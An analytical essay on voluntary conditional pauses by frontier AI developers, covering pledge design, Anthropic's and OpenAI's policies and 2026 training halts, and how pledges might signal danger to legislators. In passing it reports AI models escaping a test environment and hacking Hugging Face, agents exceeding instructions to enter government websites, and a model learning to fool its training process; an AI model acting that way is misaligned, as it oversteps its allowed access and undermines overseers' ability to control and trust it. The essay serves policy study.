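# Effects of voluntary conditional pauses by AI developers on regulation and on other firms

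## What a conditional pause is and how it could matter

A conditional pause is a public commitment by an AI company to halt some of its work if a stated condition is met. The condition may concern the company's own systems, such as a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, or other companies, such as all of them stopping too. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several developers have published such pledges since 2023. In the summer of 2026, after AI models broke into outside computer systems during testing, the heads of the largest companies began to endorse slower development.

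Such a pledge is worth studying because it may affect more than the company that makes it. In June 2026, Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that a halt by one company alone would accomplish little beyond changing which company leads. A halt, or even the promise of one, could accomplish much more if it also prompted governments and rivals to act.

### The parts of a pledge

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". To anyone outside the company, it matters just as much which work stops and what happens if the company breaks its word.

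It is hard to test whether a model has reached the trigger for a conditional pause. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the usual form of the commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay its work if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire and gives the example of a model that could coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The most direct test would be to give ordinary people the model and some basic equipment and see whether they produced the weapon, but nobody can run that test. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so most testing consists of much simpler exercises, such as answering questions about biology. A low score on an easy test is some evidence that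 the model lacks the capability, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has it. The model may also do badly because the testers prompted it badly, or do well because it had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky's partial remedy is a buffer, which means that the company acts when a model comes near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

The company itself usually judges whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed one of its thresholds, while admitting that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company also has a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would bring expensive safeguards or a halt. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave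 this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy that month.

The conditions for ending a pause get less attention than the conditions for starting one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a survey of possible exit conditions for treaties, notes that most proposals to limit AI development envision an eventual end, because a permanent limit would forgo the technology's benefits. A company that pauses also has to choose how its pause will end. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger. Pausing "until it is safe" addresses the danger directly, but again raises the question of who judges safety.

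The usual penalty for breaking a promise to pause is embarrassment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether their published policies committed them to pause development when safeguards fell short. The top four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. A company can also change its pledge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board must approve changes, and the company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The company could therefore, in principle, replace a commitment on the day it was due to apply.

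### Where work can stop

A pause could stop work at one or more stages of an AI model's development and use. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model absorbs vast quantities of data (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The company's staff can then use the model, often to write code and run research. Finally, the company may release it to customers.

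A company can pause work at one stage, such as training or release, and continue the rest, since at any moment it has different models at different stages. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. Work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In April, Anthropic had instead withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its skill at finding software flaws, but let a closed network of partners use it, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported. By August Anthropic had an even more capable model that it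 meant to keep for internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Some companies' policies distinguish between withholding a model from release and stopping development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares company policies, including one under which the company does not release a model at the "high" risk level and stops development at the "critical" level.

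The effects of a pause, and how visible it is to outsiders, depend on which stage of development the company halts. Halting release means losing sales immediately, but staff can still use the withheld model to help build its successor, so capability may grow as fast as before. Halting pretraining slows the next generation of models while current products stay on sale. Outsiders quickly notice when a product fails to appear, but they have no similar way to observe a training run. Rivals and regulators therefore learn little from an announcement that a company "has paused" if it doesn't name the stage.

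### Danger, reciprocity and the lead

Conditional pauses differ most in the kind of condition they set. Three invented companies can show how.

Alder promises: "If our tests show that a model could guide a novice to a biological weapon, we will stop training larger models until our safeguards reliably block that help." This is a danger-triggered pledge. Its condition is a finding about the company's own models or safeguards, so Alder can carry it out without anyone's cooperation. The wording does not specify which tests count, how reliable the safeguards must be, or whether Alder's staff may keep using the dangerous model in the meantime. It also leaves open whether Alder would keep waiting if another company released an equally dangerous model with no safeguards. Real pledges have wavered on this point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not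 to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were, in principle, conditional on what others did.

Birch promises: "We will stop training frontier models if every other frontier developer verifiably stops." *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a few hundred marchers in San Francisco demanding a very similar reciprocal pledge from the head of every major AI company in July 2026. The pledge is appealing because Birch has to stop only if all its competitors do. But if five developers made this promise and all kept training, none would have broken it. The promises only forbid a developer from continuing once the other four have stopped,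 so they do nothing to get the first four to stop. A common starting date or a government might do that. Birch also hasn't said which developers "every other" includes, such as whether a state laboratory in another country counts, or what it would accept as proof. Anthropic observed that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could inherit the lead.

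Cedar promises, "As long as no rival is within a year of us, we will hold back each new model until we have made a strong case that it is safe." This pledge binds the company only while it keeps that lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains the reasoning behind this approach, which it calls a "surgical pause". If the West were on the verge of building dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could spend almost the whole two years on safety and still build it first. A single leading company could in theory do the same without anyone else's agreement, but it may not know how long its lead is or how close dangerous AI is.

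Anthropic's current policy includes a real pledge like Cedar's. If the company is about to have a model that can automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic warns in the same policy that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. The delay can also end with the safety problem unsolved, when the race has become close and the temptation to hurry is greatest.

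### Sympathy, commitment and halt

"I would support a pause if everyone joined" expresses sympathy but, unlike Birch's similar-sounding pledge, does not promise any action. A commitment states what the speaker will do and when, clearly enough that an outsider could later check. A halt is an actual stop in development, with or without a prior promise.

The events of 12 September 2026 show how easily these are confused. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their endorsements varied a good deal, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* shows. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", which commits xAI to nothing. Demis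 Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei's own firm commitment was also about evaluators, and he wrote explicitly that pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities) does not mean halting training. None of the four promised to stop anything. The letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July also asked for the ability to brake, not for a stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

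Some statements fall in between, such as Anthropic's in June that, if systems for verification existed, "we expect that we would" slow or pause provided other developers verifiably did too. This is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, which is harder to break than a promise, but readers may not notice the difference. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that people had easily taken Anthropic's earlier policy for a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and held the company responsible for that impression. Such readings matter a lot because legislators and rivals react to what they believe the company has promised. Vague wording may therefore influence them as much as firm wording, at least until somebody reads the text closely.

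Developers can also pause without having made a pledge. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month so that it could repair them. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the freeze. Such a pause may make a model safer, but other companies can't plan around it. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler made a similar criticism of the summer's training pauses. He said they were a good first step, but that the field needed pacing that others could predict and verify.

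### Effects on others, and the trouble with proving them

A conditional pause might change which policies governments will consider. Politicians can support only a certain range of measures without losing office or looking extreme (the Overton window), and a legislator can more easily propose mandatory halts if the companies have said they could accept one. Good evidence of this effect would be officials taking up the idea after rejecting or ignoring it, especially if they cited a pledge or copied its terms into a bill. Press commentary is much weaker evidence. Berkowitz thought 12 September might go down as "the day AI changed"; Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted a day later that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. A pause could also make governments less willing to regulate, if politicians decide that companies that restrain themselves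 do not need a law.

A pledge binds at most the company that made it, so enforcement against a firm that declines to join requires a separate rule, such as a statute, a licence or a condition in a government contract. Pledges might still make enforcement more likely, because companies that have paused have good reason to want their rivals to pause too, and regulators can see from their example what compliance looks like. Evidence of this effect would be an investigation, a penalty or a lost contract in which officials held a firm to the standard its rivals had pledged, rather than speeches calling for enforcement.

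Rivals may follow the first company, ignore its pledge, or speed up to take advantage of it. A rival has followed if it gives up work it would otherwise have done, or binds itself to terms that depend on the first company's. A friendly post on social media is weak evidence of following because it takes little effort.

Each of these tests requires knowing what would have happened without the pledge, which is hard to judge in 2026 because so much else happened. Anthropic's June statement came days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes researchers who suspected a business strategy. In July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident appears to have alarmed people inside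 and outside the companies and prompted the employees' letter. In early August the US government set up a voluntary security review for advanced models, and in September, days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) recounts. If a government tightened its rules after these events, the pledges might have persuaded it, but so might the hacking. The prospect of regulation may even lead companies to make pledges.

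The training pauses of August are a small example of the same problem. Nolan found that some people in the industry saw them as a direct result of the employees' letter. OpenAI gave two other causes, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's pause became public two weeks after OpenAI's, but Anthropic had just had incidents of its own and so had reason to pause without a rival's example. Anthropic did write that OpenAI's disclosure of its incident had prompted Anthropic's own investigation in July. In that case, OpenAI influenced Anthropic by disclosing a hazard rather than by making a pledge.

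The question can still be studied. The order of events can rule out some explanations, and a law that repeats a pledge's unusual wording was probably influenced by it. Withdrawn pledges may be even more useful as evidence. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. If Anthropic's pledge had been keeping other companies from weakening their own, they should have started to do so that spring, before the summer's hacking incidents gave every developer a separate reason to be careful.

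## What AI companies have promised and done since 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause training if its models grew faster than its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies. Anthropic had hoped that developers would compete on safety, in what it calls a race to the top, and that the voluntary policies would later inform laws. It withdrew the commitment to pause in February 2026.

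### Promises triggered by danger

Anthropic's 2023 policy was a danger-triggered pledge. It set out a series of capability levels and the safeguards required at each. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left the upper ones largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need. The promise was therefore least clear for the most dangerous models, since Anthropic had yet to write the standard it would have to meet.

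Anthropic loosened some terms of its policy well before 2026. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also changed its response to a model's being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Originally this ability would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but after the change it triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the ability, at the level it had first imagined, did not require those safeguards. That may well be right, since people learn more about a danger as they get closer to it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed a threshold because it learned something or because its models were about to reach it.

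The pledge does not seem to have stopped any training run. Its main effect was on the preparation of safeguards. Anthropic built filters, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers, so that it could keep releasing models even if they might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It switched on this level of safeguards in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable. Anthropic says the policy made the work urgent inside the company, which is plausible because a team whose unfinished work would delay a launch tends to get resources.

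### What Anthropic removed in February 2026, and what it kept

In version 3.0 Anthropic separated the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from its recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They now include the strictest standards. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer of a model that can automate the work of a top research team make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage consists of ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and a published report that an outside expert has reviewed. The plan does not require the company to stop if it can't make the strong argument.

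In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic still promises to "delay AI development and deployment" in two situations, though PC Gamer was close to right in reporting that the company had dropped explicit references to pausing. Anthropic would delay if it had a significant lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or about to have one, could show that catastrophic risk was contained, and this delay would last until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

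Together, the clauses don't cover the case that people worry about most. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one of the rivals is careless. Neither clause requires a delay, because Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors are not all safe. The same is true if Anthropic can't see a rival's precautions well enough to judge them. The clause about safe competitors resembles a reciprocal pledge, but it only commits Anthropic to match its rivals' precautions, not to join them in stopping.

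Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason for the change. It argued that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes an interview in which co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, but this settled little, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Another reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, some of the safeguards looked impossible for one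 company to build alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason for better tests or for stopping earlier, and Anthropic had been applying the safeguards in doubtful cases. The impossibility of the safeguards is a stranger reason for dropping a promise to pause, since such a promise is meant for models that nobody can yet secure. So the argument depends on the collective action problem, particularly on whether a lone pause would leave the world less safe. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it admitted "has not yet arisen".

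Anthropic replaced the promise with duties to explain itself. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high but goes ahead anyway, partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must also publish an analysis of those rivals and an account of what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust that helps to govern the company must approve the report. A company could meet all these requirements without slowing down, but it would have to admit publicly that it was running a serious risk, and legislators could quote the admission.

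### The pledge that protesters asked for

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI defined this as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise is almost the reverse of a pledge like Cedar's, since OpenAI would stop because it was behind, whereas Cedar slows down because it is ahead. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was value-aligned, and companies seldom conclude that a competitor deserves to win. The spirit of the clause is also hard to find in OpenAI's recent writing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues for a "competitive AI ecosystem in which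 many companies can succeed" and writes that developers must continue to compete.

Activists have campaigned for a simpler promise. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get Demis Hassabis to commit publicly to a halt on frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to one. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused too, and he answered, "I think so." The campaign Stop the AI Race marched for the same commitment in March, before its July march in San Francisco.

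Probably no chief executive has made the pledge in that form. Hassabis came closest, but he was answering a hypothetical question when he said "I think so", and he did not specify what Google DeepMind would stop or how it would know that the others had stopped. In September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at an internal meeting with OpenAI's staff, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. His suggestion did not commit the company to anything.

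In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. On safety, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a danger-triggered pledge of a sort, but it depends on the company changing its mind and includes no test for when it should. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. Mowshowitz also wanted him to answer a question from Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten about whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei thinks it would be, his objection is to the difficulty of arranging a pause, which better verification could address.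 Otherwise, even a perfect agreement would not persuade Anthropic to join.

Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 suggests the first answer. After describing how far AI had begun to speed up AI research, the company argued that the leading developers should have a way to slow or pause training together and to verify that each was doing so. According to a summary from Fudan University, the aim was to gain time for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) and for institutions to adapt. Anthropic's research institute then announced plans to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors. The company asked for the option of a pause but did not propose to start one, and said only that it expected to join if verification existed. June's proposal and November's essay can be reconciled on feasibility, because such verification does not exist yet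 and a pause without it might well be infeasible, but the word "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the earlier text.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to only one step, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The plan's remaining steps, which Anthropic could not carry out alone, were common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.

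Evaluators matter to the reciprocal pledge because having an inspector inside the company is one of the few practical ways to confirm that a rival has stopped. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them the full access of an employee, because both have intellectual property to protect. Training methods are among the companies' most valuable secrets, so an inspector kept away from those secrets might miss a hidden training run.

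OpenAI proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. It favours defining these common thresholds by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It has published its own perplexity figures over time despite their commercial sensitivity. If rivals did the same, each could at least see how far the others had got. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international rules on when development should slow or stop, but this promise does not restrict its own training.

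### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best example of a company acting on a pledge tied to dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, describes levels of dangerous capability and what the company must do at each. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The framework required it to slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place, and it announced that it would, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company had published the threshold in advance and acted on preliminary evidence.

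But the pledge explains only part of what OpenAI did that summer. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and before the finding about Astra, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new, better protected systems. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. The condition for resuming was unusually clear, since each piece of work could restart once it met the new security standard.

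The next halt was broader and its terms were vaguer. In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*), but did not specify which safeguards or who had to be confident. It later wrote about the pause in the past tense, without saying when training had restarted or what evidence had satisfied it.

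OpenAI had good reason to suspend evaluations, because its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. But evaluations are how a developer learns whether a model is dangerous. A company that suspends them learns less about whether its models have become safer, so it has to rely more on checks of its security systems when it decides to resume.

OpenAI said the September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Siddiqui reported that earlier that month the company was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Some of the chips that the pause left idle may have been useful for serving customers. If so, the pause was less of a sacrifice than OpenAI's statement suggests, and rivals had less reason to see it as proof of sincerity.

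On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not give a date or a test for lifting the hold on release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, presented such holds as part of the company's normal procedure. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches the public. The company accepted that the new requirements slow its releases.

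The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was the more conditional of the two September decisions. The model fell short of a safety standard, although outsiders don't know exactly what the standard was. The training pause looks more like a response to an emergency. OpenAI said the pause was for safety and security work and did not say that a published threshold had been crossed. A rival could not have predicted it from anything OpenAI had promised.

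### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's halts before November were also responses to particular problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later defended the company's record by citing its decision to delay the release of its Mythos model for four months. In February the company had noticed that the same model was learning to fool its training process, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Most of this training resumed once the company had built a filter to catch escape attempts, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

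In mid-August, however, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Some of its training environments were probably closed at the time, but this does not really contradict the report, because Anthropic had stopped certain tasks and not the models' development as a whole. Still, the mid-August headline alone would have given the impression that Anthropic was refusing to pause, and the announcement two weeks later that it had already done so.

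On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and he wrote that the decision was not prompted by a security incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the time. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder for hackers to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, though it didn't find all of them during the delay.

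The delay covers the initial training of one future model. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had continued to release models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company is still doing research and selling its existing products.

Amodei called the delays "costly" and argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company lost six weeks of progress at that speed, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before. The real loss is probably smaller, since only one stage of the work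 has stopped. On the day of the announcement, eleven days after Anthropic went public, its shares rose almost 16%. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

The promise Anthropic kept in February would oblige it to wait if it had a "significant lead." If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei's figure suggests, Anthropic will rarely have such a lead, and any lead it had would not last long.

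The November delay was a unilateral pause. Anthropic did not start it in response to anything found in its models, or make it depend on what any rival did. Only its end is conditional. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will judge that progress itself and has not published a measure of what would be satisfactory. OpenAI's pauses did not depend on rivals either, though OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In February, Kaplan had argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Nine months later, Anthropic, which had given up its promise to pause, stopped part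 of its work for a short period that it chose itself, while its competitors were free to continue.

Alongside the delay, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on future ones. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention. Rivals can plan around this rule more easily than around any of the year's halts, because it has a fixed length and a recurring trigger. However, two weeks is short, and the wait ends whether or not the model is safe. Nobody outside the company can see whether its researchers start early, but an embedded evaluator with access to its internal systems could.

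## How a company's pledge changes which policies seem possible

Joseph Overton developed the idea now called the Overton window in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that argues for free markets and limited government. According to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on bills can still influence policy. Overton ranked the possible policies on a subject by how much government intervention each involves (Lehman, *The Overton Window*, 2010). The window is the range of policies in this ranking that politicians believe they can safely support.

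A ranking of frontier AI policies from least to most strict might start with no special rules, followed by published safety reports, compulsory tests, licences, halts that take effect when a model crosses a threshold, and finally a ban on further training. The Overton window, the range of policies a politician can safely support, can widen to include compulsory halts or shift towards them. In both cases a politician can propose such halts, but opposing all regulation becomes risky only if the window shifts.

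The Overton window describes a political change without explaining it. A policy is usually judged to be inside the window because politicians support it and keep their jobs, so a shift in the window can't also explain their support. Lehman thinks politicians mostly react to changes in society and rarely lead them. The Mackinac Center's example is drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and the campaign for tough penalties took decades. On this view, one company's announcement should not change much within a few months. But the Mackinac Center also accepts that beliefs about facts can move the window even when they are false, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to support for the war.

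The range of AI policies that seemed politically possible had clearly changed by June 2026. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she began organising the campaign group PauseAI US three years earlier, AI safety experts told her a pause was all but impossible. Now Mitt Romney, a former presidential candidate, was calling the risk of extinction from AI an urgent national priority. A former White House AI adviser, who a year before had wanted to let companies proceed, endorsed an article arguing that development should stop immediately if the chief executives' warnings were true. None of Elmore's examples involves a company's promise to stop, but the endorsed article relied on executives' warnings, which suggests that their statements can affect which policies seem possible.

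A pledge could change which policies seem possible by convincing people that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or by keeping officials who propose strict rules from looking extreme. It might also counter the objection that stopping is impossible, or change the positions that lawmakers try to compromise between.

### Warnings and halts as evidence of danger

AI companies know more than legislators about their own models, but legislators have reason to doubt what the companies tell them. A costly signal is an act that persuades because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept the political, reputational or financial loss it involves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in 2023.

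*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article on international relations, describes the two best-known ways to send a costly signal. One is to sink costs, which means giving up something that can't be recovered. The other is to tie one's hands, which means accepting a penalty that applies only if one later breaks one's word. A company that halts training sinks costs because it can't get the lost weeks back. A company that publishes a pledge to pause if a specified danger arises ties its hands, though loosely if the only penalty for breaking the pledge is embarrassment.

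Bayes' rule shows how much difference the cost can make. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger from frontier models is serious, and a company then gives a speech warning about it. A speech costs the company little, and a warning can also attract attention or make a product sound powerful, so the legislator thinks the company would give the speech with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it were not. In 100 such cases, the danger would be serious in 20, and the company would warn in 18 of those. It would also warn in 48 of the other 80. The danger would therefore be serious in 18 of the 66 cases with a warning, so a legislator who hears the speech should raise the estimate from 20% to about 27%.

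Now suppose the company stops training instead. The probability that it would do this is 0.5 if the danger is serious but only 0.05 if it is not, because stopping is expensive. It therefore stops in 10 of the 20 dangerous worlds and 4 of the 80 safe ones. The legislator's estimate of the probability that the danger is serious should rise to 10 out of 14, or about 71%.

If *p* is the starting probability that the danger is serious, and the company acts with probability *a* when it is serious and *b* when it is not, the probability after the company acts is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, this depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Even when the danger is serious, the company is less likely to halt than to give a speech, but the halt is much stronger evidence of danger because its ratio is 10 and the speech's is 1.5.

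The result depends heavily on how much the legislator suspects the company's motives. A company might stop training because it is short of chips, because it wants to look responsible before selling shares, or because it hopes for rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the company has such a commercial motive, and that a company with this motive would halt half the time whether or not the danger was serious. The probability of a halt in a safe world rises from 0.05 to 0.185 (that is, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5). After a halt, the legislator's estimate of the probability of serious danger is then only about 40%. If the legislator is certain of the commercial motive, the halt provides no information and the estimate stays at 20%.

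Even a clearly expensive halt proves only that the company is worried, and the company may be wrong. The small probability that a company would halt when there is no real danger must therefore include honest false alarms as well as bluffs.

A reciprocal pledge is more persuasive than the speech but less persuasive than the halt. The company gives up nothing unless other companies agree to stop, but an insincere company takes some risk that they will. If the company would make the pledge with probability 0.7 when the danger is serious and 0.3 when it is not, the legislator should raise their estimate that the danger is serious from 20% to about 37%. The right values for those two probabilities depend on how likely the other companies are to agree. If everyone expects them to refuse, the pledge is little better than a speech. If a deal is close, the pledge is more persuasive, but a company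 still loses less by stopping with its rivals than by stopping alone. A joint stop may even benefit the leading company, because its rivals could no longer catch up.

By the same arithmetic, a danger-triggered pledge could reassure legislators for as long as the company keeps training, and make them less inclined to regulate. If a legislator expects the company to halt in half of the cases where there is serious danger, continued training should lower the legislator's estimate of that danger from 20% to about 12%. This reassurance is justified only if the company's tests would detect the danger and the company would then keep its word. By 2026, Anthropic's thresholds had become so ambiguous that the first condition was doubtful.

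*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good behaviour. When a company halts development, those signals might include naming the stage it has stopped and giving an embedded evaluator access to confirm the halt. Legislators would also see from these details how expensive the halt is.

### Why it matters who gives the warning

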